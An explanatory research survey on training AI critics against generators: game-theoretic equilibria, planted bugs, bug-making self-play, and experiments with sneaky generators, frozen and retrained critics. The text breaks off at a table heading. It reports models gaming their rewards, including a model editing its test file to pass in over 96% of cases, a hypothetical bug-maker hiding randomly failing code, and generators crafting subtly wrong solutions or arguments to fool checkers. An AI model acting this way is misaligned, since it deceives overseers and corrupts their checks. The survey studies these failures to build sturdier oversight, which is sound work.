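A small example shows why training goes wrong when the generator leads. The right answer is "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The generator can either send a message that reveals the answer or send the same message every time. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the critic gives to "yes". If the message reveals the answer, the critic gives "yes" a probability of zero in half of all cases, so the generator's average penalty is infinite. If the message is always the same, the critic can do no better than 50%, and the penalty is one bit. The generator therefore commits to sending the same message every time, even when the right answer is "yes" and it could prove that. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation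 tactic.

The logarithm matters in this example. If the generator's reward were the probability of "yes", it would average 1/2 with either strategy, so the useless message would have no advantage. Going first therefore doesn't lead to a bad outcome for the generator under every reward, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the generator go first in prover-estimator debate.

When the critic leads, it has to choose a method of checking that will hold up against the generator's response. It does worse with a method that has a gap, because the generator will find and exploit the gap, so it chooses a method that is complete and sound. This argument assumes that such a method is among the critic's options. The worry is that no critic of feasible size has one. If so, the theorem doesn't apply, and the leading critic picks the least bad method available.

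In Theorem 1, Kirchner and colleagues extend the result to written solutions, with a helpful generator and a sneaky one. They prove that when the critic leads, an equilibrium exists if and only if checking is complete and sound. The generators can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, with no limit on size or computing time. A critic that accepts even one wrong solution to one problem therefore cannot be in equilibrium, because some sneaky generator will produce that solution.

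Real generators are limited, so the critic and generator can be at equilibrium even if the critic has gaps, provided no generator of the relevant size will ever find them. That is enough for safety against those generators, but the guarantee may not hold once someone trains a stronger one.

The proof also assumes that the critic's loss at equilibrium is zero. This is reasonable for a critic of unlimited size, which could compute whether each solution is correct. For a critic of limited size, the lowest achievable loss may be above zero. Even its best strategy as leader may then let some wrong solutions through, so reaching an equilibrium would not guarantee that the critic is sound.

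The theorem also requires that a helpful generator always gets a higher reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one, and that a sneaky generator always gets a higher reward for a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues point out that the basic loop, which uses just the critic's score as the generator's reward, doesn't meet this condition. Meeting it requires ground truth for the generator's reward as well as for the critic's training.

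Each round of ordinary retraining trains the critic, freezes it and then trains the generator against it. The critic therefore moves first, but unlike a true leader, which chooses its strategy by anticipating the reply, it is only fitted to the work of earlier generators. Anil and colleagues also chose not to compute the critic's best strategy as leader, because doing so often takes too much computation. They instead looked for an equilibrium of the game in which both players move at once. They then froze the critic and trained the generator further against it to test whether the critic would have held up as a leader.

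### Does training reach an equilibrium?

An equilibrium can exist without training ever finding it. The game of careless and careful work from the start shows how this can happen. In it, the generator is careless 20% of the time at equilibrium, and the critic reads closely 40% of the time. Suppose the two start at 30% and 40% and take turns to update. Each changes its rate by a hundredth of the points that it would gain on average by switching from one option to the other:

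1. The generator is too careless, so the critic reads more.
2. Careless work now pays less, so the generator becomes more careful.
3. Once carelessness falls below 20%, close reading is no longer worth its cost, and the critic reads less.
4. Careless work pays again, and the generator returns to it.

The rate of carelessness swings between about 10% and 30%, and the rate of close reading between about 30% and 50%. A full cycle takes about 63 updates by each side. Both rates average their equilibrium values over a cycle but never settle at them. If both sides update at once instead of taking turns, the swings grow by more than a third with each cycle until one of the rates reaches 0% or 100%.

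Training each side to completion before switching makes the cycle more extreme. The generator goes from always careless to always careful and back, while the critic alternates between reading everything and reading nothing. This is one reason to train a critic on the work of all earlier generators, as Kirchner and colleagues do, and not just the latest. The critic can then still catch old tricks, and each new generator changes the training mix less than the one before, although the current pair may still not settle down.

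The cycling game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each side randomises between its options, but a single trained network may not be able to randomise this way. Arora and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a simple game with no equilibrium in fixed strategies, and they turn it into a toy GAN with the same problem. They get around this by building a larger generator that mixes many smaller ones internally. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) lists as an open problem whether that construction also works for games that are not zero-sum. Training a critic against a generator usually isn't zero-sum, because both sides gain when the critic accepts sound work.

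Arora and colleagues wrote in 2017 that convergence "remains widely open", though there are positive results for small cases. Anil and colleagues prove that, in a toy problem, gradient descent reaches the reliable method of checking when the two sides update simultaneously, but ends in useless messages when the generator leads. The positive proof assumes that the critic learns much faster than the generator, and that the generator cannot send the message that proves "yes" when the answer is "no". A proof that nobody can forge leaves no room for hidden flaws, so the result provides little evidence about the harder case where the generator can hide them. Even in a simple image task, Anil and colleagues found that the critic's performance fluctuated throughout training, and they reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs.

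Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently for large neural networks, and they aim for an "approximate local equilibrium". In a local equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its parameters slightly, although a large change might help a lot. Similarly, the critics in the 200-bit experiment had stopped improving, although a completely different critic of modest size would have caught nearly every forgery. Retraining from the same starting point with the same method could well have produced the same result.

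No general theorem establishes whether alternating gradient updates will reach a full equilibrium, stop at a local one or keep cycling. The answer probably differs between kinds of flaw. Cycling requires a critic that can respond, so it affects flaws the critic can catch. For example, an old trick may return after the critic has stopped checking for it. More training doesn't help the critic respond to flaws where it has no advantage. If such flaws increase the generator's reward, their share keeps rising while the critic's scores continue to look normal.

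## What can a critic learn from flaws it never finds?

A critic can learn from a flaw it missed only if something other than its own verdict labels the flaw. In many review systems, a person confirms or rejects each concern the critic raises, but nobody looks at the work it passed.

McAleese and colleagues asked people to check the "flawless" ChatGPT answers in which their critic had reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. A critique helps the person who checks it, but these figures don't include flaws that both the critic and the first rater missed.

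Tests and known answers can label work as right or wrong even when the critic notices nothing, though a failing test rarely identifies the faulty line. When a flaw is planted, its location is usually known too, except in an obfuscated argument, whose author can know that it is wrong without knowing where.

| Source of labels | Labels flaws the critic missed? | Gives the location? | Flaws it leaves out |
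|---|---|---|---|
| People checking the critic's comments | No | Yes, if the comment is right | Everything in work the critic passed |
| Tests and known answers | Yes | Rarely | Flaws that don't change a tested result |
| Planted flaws | Yes | Usually | Flaws nobody thought of planting |

### Training on planted bugs

Most of the training data for CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues built, came from bugs that contractors planted. After planting a bug and describing it, the contractor ranked that description against three critiques written by models. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well with the reward model. Even if all three model critiques missed the bug, the contractor's description named it, so the reward model could still learn to give higher scores to critiques that named the bug. But the critic couldn't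 earn a higher score this way until it wrote such a critique itself.

In automated evaluations by GPT-4, critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs than critics whose training included planted bugs. The team suspected this was because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to compare them with. By a rough extrapolation, matching CriticGPT on planted bugs without the special training would have taken about 30 times as much pre-training computation.

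CriticGPT also beat a similarly trained version of ChatGPT on natural bugs, so at least some of what it learned carried over. But human raters had already caught all the natural bugs in that test, so the result provides little evidence about bugs that people miss.

Language models can plant flaws much more cheaply than contractors can. *FormalRx* (2026) covers errors in translating mathematical statements into a formal language. A model planted errors in 17,000 correct translations, producing 70,000 candidates. About 56,000 of these compiled, and 52,521 passed a second model's check of the label. The other 6% or so of the compiling candidates failed the check, although each was meant to contain an error. An intended error can be harmless, for example when a condition changes from "greater than" to "at least" but the two numbers are never equal.

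Fixed rules label flaws more reliably but cover a narrower range. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses templates to create 20,000 faulty reasoning steps, with errors such as confusing AND with OR. *Peer Pressure* (2026) instead has a model plant security weaknesses that leave the existing tests passing, and also has it write clean changes for comparison.

Planted flaws may not be enough to train a critic, even when they closely match natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared planted errors with 100 real mistakes a model made in multiplication. The planting program matched nearly all of the real mistakes within 10,000 samples each, yet training on its errors failed to teach models to correct themselves. Correcting one's own work differs from reviewing someone else's, but the result is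 a reason not to judge a training set only by how realistic its flaws are.

### When every attempt fails

A critic trained by reinforcement learning may learn nothing from a flaw even when the label is correct. GRPO, for example, compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of the other attempts in its group. If the critic has to name the bug and every attempt misses it, all the attempts get the same reward and none is reinforced.

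If each attempt finds the bug with probability p, all K attempts miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates this for groups of 16 attempts. The chance that all 16 fail is 2.8% when p is 20% and 18.5% when p is 10%. For a bug that the critic finds once in 1,000 attempts, it is 98.4%. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with almost no successes the "dead zone".

A critic that only answers "sound" or "flawed" still earns some reward, because guessing is right about half the time. But if its guesses are unrelated to the flaw, the rewards don't teach it anything useful. Scoring individual reasoning steps doesn't necessarily help either. Some methods estimate a step's value by how often attempts that continue from it succeed, and *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that these methods give no signal if all those attempts fail.

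Hints can help a model learn from some problems it never solves on its own. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives the model the start of a correct solution and has it write the rest, which makes many of these problems learnable. Developers who know where a planted bug is could similarly tell the critic which file to read, then give less specific hints as it improves. This should help when the main difficulty is the length of the pull request.

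It would help much less with the table of security keys that comes from a secret 128-bit seed. If a hint gives 108 of the bits, the critic only has to try about a million seeds. But each additional missing bit doubles that number, so a critic that can handle 20 missing bits is still far from being able to handle 128.

### A pattern that training can miss

Supervised training shows the model the right answer, so the model doesn't need a successful attempt to learn from. Even then, the usual training method can get almost no signal from a pattern that a short program finds easily.

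Suppose each piece of work has 20 yes-or-no features, written as bits. The work is flawed if an odd number of the bits in some secret subset are 1, and sound otherwise. This kind of rule is called a parity. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible subsets.

Linear algebra finds the right one quickly. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each labelled example then gives an equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With only three bits, the examples might be:

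- 110 is flawed, so s₁ + s₂ = 1
- 011 is flawed, so s₂ + s₃ = 1
- 111 is sound, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Putting the first equation into the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The secret subset is therefore the first and third bits.

A wrong subset fits each random example half the time. With 20 bits, the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit after 30 examples is about 0.001. So 30 correctly labelled examples are nearly always enough to identify the right one, and solving the equations takes only around ten thousand bit operations.

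Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, makes many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that most reduces the error. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved that for parities this direction hardly depends on which subset is correct. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess with 19 of the 20 membership bits right is no more accurate than a coin flip, and gradient descent can't reach the answer through small improvements.

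Let F_h(w) be the network's average error with weights w when h is the correct parity. If h is chosen at random, then for inputs of d bits

Var( ∇F_h(w) ) ≤ G(w)² / 2ᵈ

where ∇F_h(w) is the gradient and G(w) limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. The part of the gradient that depends on the secret subset therefore has a typical size of at most G/1,024 for 20 bits and G/32,768 for 30 bits. The bound applies to networks of any design, so a deeper or wider one doesn't avoid the problem.

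They also trained networks large enough to compute any parity of the given length. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training. The task is easier at 20 bits, because there are only about a million possible inputs and a long training run could include them all.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that this result doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, can't learn parities. A suitable algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual examples. The linear algebra also depends on clean labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, a set of 30 examples is free of errors only about 4% of the time.

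Still, a trained critic can perform much worse than a model of its size could, as with the forged 200-bit strings. A language model that can run code might test for a parity by solving the equations, but reinforcement learning could strengthen that approach only after the model had tried it.

More detailed labels can greatly improve learning. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks k small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and asked them whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. Networks trained only on that answer learned slowly, and for larger k they made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that also got a label for each line did far better in 2,500 steps. This is a reason to train critics on planted flaws with recorded locations rather than on a bare pass or fail.

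### Making and fixing bugs by self-play

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant bugs that resemble a model's natural mistakes. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, trained one model both to make bugs and to fix them:

1. The model receives a programming task with a correct solution and writes four buggy versions.
2. A bug counts as valid if the program runs but fails at least one test.
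3. The same model receives each valid bug, along with the output of the failing tests, and makes four attempts to fix it.
4. Each fix that passes all the tests earns 1 point. The bug-maker earns 1 point if one, two or three of the four attempts succeed. It loses 0.2 points if none or all of them do, and 1 point for an invalid bug.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 900 Python tasks and tested it on 127 others, each with buggy programs from four sources. Annotators planted the "human" bugs in correct solutions and edited a model's faulty programs to make a second set. The other two sets contain mistakes that Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b made when attempting the tasks. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed.

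| Training | Human bugs | Human-edited model errors | Qwen-7B errors | gpt-oss-20b errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Fixer only, with a frozen bug-maker | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Standard self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

In standard self-play, a bug only had to break a test and be hard enough to fix. Nothing rewarded the bug-maker for making realistic mistakes, and its bugs became less realistic. The fixer kept getting better at repairing those bugs, but its success rate on the benchmark rose at first and later fell, especially on bugs that people had written or edited.

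Choi and colleagues conclude that self-play improved repair of synthetic bugs but harmed repair of human-written ones. The size of the harm is unclear. In the main results, the self-play model scored 63.7% on human-written bugs, above the untrained model's 58.3%, so the loss there is relative to a better point earlier in training. In a separate comparison, standard self-play fixed only 31.7% of human-written bugs. Using separate models for the two roles didn't prevent the drift.

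Their remedy uses a reference set of 900 bugs in training, drawn equally from the four sources but taken from training tasks. The fixer sometimes practises on a reference bug instead of a generated one. The bug-maker gets a bonus when its edit is closer to the reference bugs than its recent edits were on average, as measured by a model that represents code as vectors. Either change alone raised the average fix rate only slightly, to 29.5% or 30.9%. Together they raised it to 36.1%, 7.0 points above standard self-play.

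That is about 36 more fixes among 508 test bugs, and roughly three quarters of the gain came from the Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b errors. The gain on human bugs was 1.3 points, or fewer than two bugs. Even 50 reference bugs helped, but the references came from the same four sources as the test bugs. Anchoring beat standard self-play by only 1.6 points on DebugBench, an outside benchmark. Developers can't collect reference examples of flaws that nobody has found, so anchoring helps only with flaws similar to known ones.

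The fixer also has an easier job than most critics, because the failing tests prove there is a bug and often suggest where to look. In a separate test of existing models, GPT-5.2 fixed 17.3% of the gpt-oss-20b errors without test output and 50.4% with it. A critic reviewing a pull request often has only passing tests, so it must first work out whether anything is wrong. If it had a failing test, it could reject the work without finding the bug.

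### What happens to bugs nobody fixes

The bug-maker's reward in this system steers it away from very hard bugs. If each attempt fixes a bug with probability p, the bug-maker's average reward for a valid bug is

1 − 1.2 · [ (1 − p)⁴ + p⁴ ].

This is 0.85 points when p is 50%, 0.21 when it is 10% and −0.15 when it is 1%. A bug that the fixer never repairs always loses 0.2 points. Self-play can therefore produce a steadily better fixer without either role spending much time on the hardest flaws. In adversarial retraining, by contrast, a generator gets its best score for work that passes the critic, however well hidden the flaw is.

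This is a sensible way to train on bugs whose difficulty varies by degrees. As the fixer improves, its repair rate on a bug may rise from 1% to 25%, and the bug-maker then earns points for making more bugs like it. But some flaws, such as those that would require factoring a large number, give the fixer no partial successes to learn from. Their fix rate stays at zero, so training keeps discouraging the bug-maker from making them.

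Other self-play systems treat unsolved bugs somewhat differently. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on whole code repositories. Its bug-maker loses 0.8 points if none or all of the repair attempts succeed. Otherwise it earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share that succeed, so it earns the most for a bug that the solver fixes only once. They also leave failed repairs in the code and give the result to the solver as a new bug. The solver gets more varied practice this way, but it still has to fix a bug at least once to learn from it.

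The penalty had little effect in Wei and colleagues' experiments. The results were almost as good when they rewarded the bug-maker only for making valid bugs, regardless of how often the solver fixed them. They suspect that the success rate over a few attempts is too noisy a signal. Bugs that were too easy caused more trouble. When asked only to introduce a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, and training on those worked worst. Telling it to delete large pieces of code or undo old changes worked better.

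*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an early test in which a model made four attempts to fix each of 63 planted bugs. It never fixed 47 of them and fixed 3 every time, so only the other 13 had the mix of successes and failures that GRPO learns from. A stronger "teacher" model fixed 17 of the 47 at least once in four attempts, and neither model fixed the other 30.

They therefore train the student on the teacher's successful repairs and then let it try again. In a small check on five bugs that the student had never fixed, it learned to fix three some of the time. After the full training, the student solved 31.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software issues, compared with 29.1% for self-play without a teacher. A teacher that solved slightly fewer of these problems than the student also helped, because it could fix some bugs that the student couldn't.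 A second critic with different strengths might likewise label flaws that the first one misses.

This still doesn't help with bugs that neither model can fix. In Liang and colleagues' system, the bug-maker gets no reward for such bugs, and the student gets no repairs to copy from them.

The original code is always available as a correct repair, so developers could train on that instead. When Choi and colleagues tried ordinary supervised training on correct solutions, the fix rate rose from about 7% to between 10% and 11% on the Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b errors, but fell from 58.3% to 46.5% on human bugs. The model did learn something from the known answers, but in this case it lost more on human bugs than it gained on the other errors.

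A capable bug-maker could also exploit the reward without teaching the solver anything. Wei and colleagues describe how it might add code that fails at random, then scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find the addition. The bug-maker could adjust how often the code fails to set the solver's success rate at whatever level earned the most reward, and the solver would have no way to improve. The researchers didn't observe this, and they note that even a very capable model might not discover the strategy without knowing how its training works. To avoid it, they recommend basing bugs on a wide range of real code and stopping self-play before the bug-maker moves far from its original instructions. Developers can limit a bug-maker this way because they use it only to give the solver practice, but the generator in adversarial retraining has to keep improving at its own task.

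## Did critics become harder to fool when they were retrained?

Retrained critics became harder to fool in most of the published experiments. Either a generator needed more training to get wrong work past the retrained critic, or the retrained critic kept finding real errors after a frozen one had mostly stopped. The best evidence still comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who trained a generator specifically to attack the critic and then tested the critic against attackers it had never faced.

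### The grade-school math experiment

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but the main critic was pre-trained with only a thousandth of the generator's compute. The same generator played the helpful or the sneaky role, depending on its prompt. A program marked each solution correct or incorrect solely by comparing its final answer with the known answer.

The generator wrote a batch of solutions for each problem and role. Training subtracted the batch's average critic score from each solution's score and then set the reward:

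- A solution that scored above average and suited its role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) earned its score.
- A solution that scored above average but didn't suit its role lost the same amount.
- Any other solution lost 1 point, whatever its answer.

A round ended when the sneaky generator's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful generator's correct ones. In the first few rounds, the sneaky generator always reached that point, but it needed more and more training steps.

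The two roles shared one set of weights, which could have slowed the sneaky one down. Kirchner and colleagues therefore also trained separate attackers that had only the sneaky job. They used three different rewards, one of which was simply the critic's score, and attacked critics of several sizes over five rounds of retraining. The attacks generally took longer against critics from later rounds, but the critic's size made a big difference, both in these attacks and in the main training:

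| Critic's size relative to the generator | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced rambling, poor solutions |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attackers could still find exploits until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attacker found an exploit after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| Same size | The critic did not become more robust from round to round |

The last row is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the best available model as the critic. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a critic much like itself, though they can't rule out that badly chosen settings caused the result. Companies that have a model review its own pull requests use roughly this pairing of generator and critic.

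The 1/1,000 critic's rise in robustness across rounds is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team chose how much data to keep from each earlier round partly by checking whether that rise occurred. They reused the same mix for the other sizes without retuning it, so the 1/100 result doesn't have this problem.

Retraining also worked much less well with a slightly different reward, which gave every solution that didn't suit its role the same fixed penalty, however convincing it was. The number of steps the sneaky generator needed to fool the critic fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5. This was probably because the two roles quickly developed different writing styles. A very small classifier could tell their solutions apart throughout training, so the critic could do well by recognising the sneaky style without checking any math. With the main reward, the classifier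 did little better than chance by the last round, so the critic had to learn something closer to checking the math.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested ordinary retraining without the two roles. In each round, they trained the generator on the critic's score alone until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. Accuracy generally took longer to fall that far in later rounds, and critics up to 1/100 of the generator's size eventually prevented the drop for the full 8,000 steps. Within that range, larger critics needed fewer rounds to do this. But when the team attacked two of these critics with the role-based rewards, the critics' robustness had improved in some rounds and not in others. A critic can apparently become robust to the attack it trains on without becoming equally robust to others.

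### Subtler mistakes and hurried readers

The sneaky generator's mistakes became harder to see. In a solution from round 0, it added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. By round 3, it could write a solution with a single false step. In one example, two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. They need three gallons, so each owes $75. The generator divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, then rounded up to four gallons and calculated that each person owed $100.

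Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of such solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the rating of the worst portion stayed very low, so GPT-4 could still detect that something was wrong. These flaws were hard for a small critic or a person in a hurry to spot, but anyone with a calculator could find the one in the paint problem.

In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements of solutions. They had at most 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training.

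Training for correct answers alone made the solutions much harder to judge. The generator began solving each question in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible, though its answers were still right. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging those from the new method. With the retrained critics, contractors judged the helpful generator's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, they did about as well as on the untrained generator's solutions, while the helpful generator got many more problems right.

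Human accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, which suggests that flaws hidden from a small critic are also harder for people to see. But this result comes from an earlier pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, with a minute per solution. Fatigue or boredom could have lowered their accuracy even if the flaws had stayed the same, and practice could have raised it. The same pilot found no significant change in human accuracy over three rounds of the version without roles. So there is decent evidence that retraining with a helpful role makes good work easier to check, but very little evidence that ordinary retraining does.

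### The cost in accuracy

The helpful generator solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful generator and 80% for the other. If checkable solutions are that much less accurate, developers will be tempted to do without them.

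Kim and Lee split the generator into a solver and a translator. They train the solver only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solution so that a critic can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator tries to write a convincing argument for a wrong answer, and receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it. The solver and the translators had 7 billion parameters and the critic had 1.5 billion. The problems were again grade-school math with an answer key.

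| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One generator trained in the original way | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The original method did far worse here than in OpenAI's experiment, and the split may not be the only reason. Kim and Lee mention that its accuracy may also have been low because the single generator had no space to reason before it wrote the solution for the critic.

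The evidence on robustness is more limited. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, but there were only two rounds. Kim and Lee did not run tests with people, although they observed that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and better structured. A preliminary experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter critic produced little improvement.

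Splitting the generator also suits code less well than math. In a math problem, the user needs the answer, and the translator's argument either supports it or doesn't. In a pull request, the solver's code runs, and it could still contain a bug even if the translator writes an excellent explanation of what it should do. To prevent this, developers would have to deploy the translator's version of the code, and the critic would have to check that version.

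### What happens when the critic stays frozen

Comparing a frozen critic with a retrained one shows more directly what retraining contributes. In *RLAC*'s coding experiments, the retrained critic's tests kept exposing real errors at about the same rate, while the frozen critic's tests became less useful. But the effect on the finished generator was small. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, the generator trained against the retrained critic solved 93.3% and the one trained against the frozen critic solved 92.1%, a difference of two problems.

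The larger benefit was that checking took fewer test runs. The retrained critic had learned which tests were worth running, so training with it took about 192,000 test runs, while a competing method that ran every available test needed about 7.86 million. Averaged over several coding benchmarks, *RLAC* scored 53.2 and the competing method 52.3, both up from 50.8.

In the biography task, an automatic checker compared every fact in the finished biographies with Wikipedia, so errors that the critic missed still counted. For an 8-billion-parameter generator writing eight sentences, the average number of false facts per biography fell from 11.97 to 3.03, while correct facts rose from 22.51 to 24.33. A method that checked every fact during training ended with 3.84 false facts per biography and needed almost six times as many checks.

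A comparison with a frozen critic used the smaller, 4-billion-parameter generator:

| | Correct facts | False facts | Share of facts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 38% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 17.5% |
| Retrained critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 18.3% |

The frozen critic did slightly better by this measure because it led the generator to write fewer facts, both correct and incorrect. *RLAC* treats this gain as superficial. A reader who wants a full biography would agree, but one who only wants to avoid errors might disagree.

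The two critics differed more in how often their objections were valid. Only about 19% of the facts that the frozen critic challenged were actually false. If the finished biographies are a fair guide, picking facts at random would have done nearly as well, so the frozen critic had lost almost all of its ability to tell false facts from true ones in the generator's new work. Around 40% of the retrained critic's objections were still valid after 16 rounds, roughly twice the rate for random picks.

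Nobody trained a separate attacker in these experiments, and the generator got no extra reward for being wrong. This setup is closer to how developers would really train a generator, but it tests the critic less severely than a sneaky generator would.

### Training without an answer key

All the experiments so far had some outside source of correct labels. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, tried to manage without one. A single model, in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both solved math problems and checked the solutions. The labels came from votes among its own answers:

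1. The model solves a problem many times and counts how often each answer comes up.
2. If at least 60% of the attempts agree, their answer becomes the label, and the model also practises checking with it.
3. If 40% to 60% agree, the most common answer becomes the label without any checking.
4. If fewer than 40% agree, the model checks up to five candidate answers, eight times each. Among those that pass more than half of their checks, the most common answer becomes the label. If none passes, training skips the problem.

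The team compared this with a version whose critic stayed frozen. The frozen critic's error rate rose above 35% as the generator changed, while the co-trained critic's fell close to zero. On AIME 2025, a hard high-school math competition, the co-trained 4-billion-parameter model got 18.2% of its answers right, compared with 9.8% for the version with the frozen critic. The co-trained model had a 47.0% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts, compared with 28.8% for the frozen-critic version. The untrained model's chance was 31.6%, so training with a frozen critic lowered it.

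The near-zero error rate probably overstates the critic's accuracy. Only about 70% of the labels were correct even late in training, so a critic trained on them could match them almost perfectly and still be wrong fairly often. Sharing weights also complicates the comparison, because practice at checking may have improved the model's problem-solving independently of any improvement in the labels.

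Voting also has a more basic weakness. If most attempts make the same mistake, the wrong answer becomes the label, and training reinforces it in both roles. In an earlier method that relied on voting alone, reward accuracy fell to around 40% late in training, whereas with co-trained checking it stayed near 80%. Checking evidently removed many of the shared mistakes, but only those the model could recognise when it rechecked the answer.

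*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applies alternating training to written proofs, where comparing final answers isn't enough. The critic learns to find problems in proofs, and the generator trains on the critic's verdicts. As the generator produces proofs that are harder to check, those proofs are used to improve the critic. To label them without human help, the developers use more computation to check each one. They also check the critic's objections, a step called "meta-verification", so that it invents fewer problems. The model performs strongly on competition mathematics, and the developers describe the training as a cycle in which each side improves the other.

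Extra checking can produce labels that a single reading can't, though the objections need checking too. Suppose one reading has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw. At least one of 64 independent readings will then find it 99.9% of the time. But if each reading of a sound proof also has a 2% chance of producing a false objection, 64 readings will produce at least one for 73% of sound proofs. Someone or something has to separate the real objections from the false ones, which is usually easier when the objection refers to a specific step.

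This way of labelling works only if the critic has a realistic chance of finding the flaw and its readings don't all fail for the same reason. Otherwise, the flawed proof enters the training set labelled as sound.

### Learning from examples of good work

A critic can also get useful labels without anyone judging whether the work is right. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to distinguish the generator's work from a set of demonstrations, using each piece's source as its label.

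The study's clearest test used an arithmetic puzzle that required the model to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returned a solution file and a test file, which it was supposed to leave unchanged. The training program ran the solution against the returned test, so the model could earn full reward by changing the test. Another model had written the demonstrations, and 10% of them used this trick.

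Ordinary reinforcement learning on the test result led the model to cheat in more than 96% of cases, even when Damani and colleagues penalised it for moving away from its starting point. They then multiplied the test result by the critic's estimate of how likely the work was to be a demonstration. When they retrained the critic alongside the model, the cheating rate ended at 1%, and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from about 20% to 60%.

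Cheating did begin to spread around step 30 of this run, and then fell back almost to zero. The probable explanation is that it had become a good clue to where the work came from. If p is the share of demonstrations with some feature and q is the share of the generator's passing work with it, an ideal critic gives work with that feature a score of

p / (p + q).

When half of the generator's passing work cheats, p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, so cheating scores about 0.17. Honest work, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, scores about 0.64. The reward for cheating falls as cheating becomes more common. The formula would stop penalising cheating once its rate fell to 10%, the rate in the demonstrations, so the measured rate of 1% is lower than the formula alone would predict.

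This is a good example of adversarial retraining working as its supporters hope. A flaw spread, the critic learned to recognise it, and the generator stopped producing it, without anyone labelling any cheating. It helped that the critic could see the altered test, unlike the secret seed used to generate a table of security keys.

The critic may also pick up on differences that don't matter. When Damani and colleagues trained one on complete short stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generator's stories swung during training. Giving the critic short summaries of plot, style and tone made training more stable. The team reduced this sort of instability through careful engineering but did not eliminate it, and they don't claim the method always prevents cheating.

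### How hard did the attackers try?

A critic can look robust if nobody has seriously attacked it. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had to decide whether to accept them. Neither model was trained for the task. The critic accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%), and 18 (9.1%) when the generator was also told that the critic was smaller and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. The paper notes that these rates cover two specific strategies and put no limit on what an adaptive generator could achieve. A generator trained against the critic might fool it more often, because it can try thousands of arguments and keep the ones that work.

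The training experiments compare as follows:

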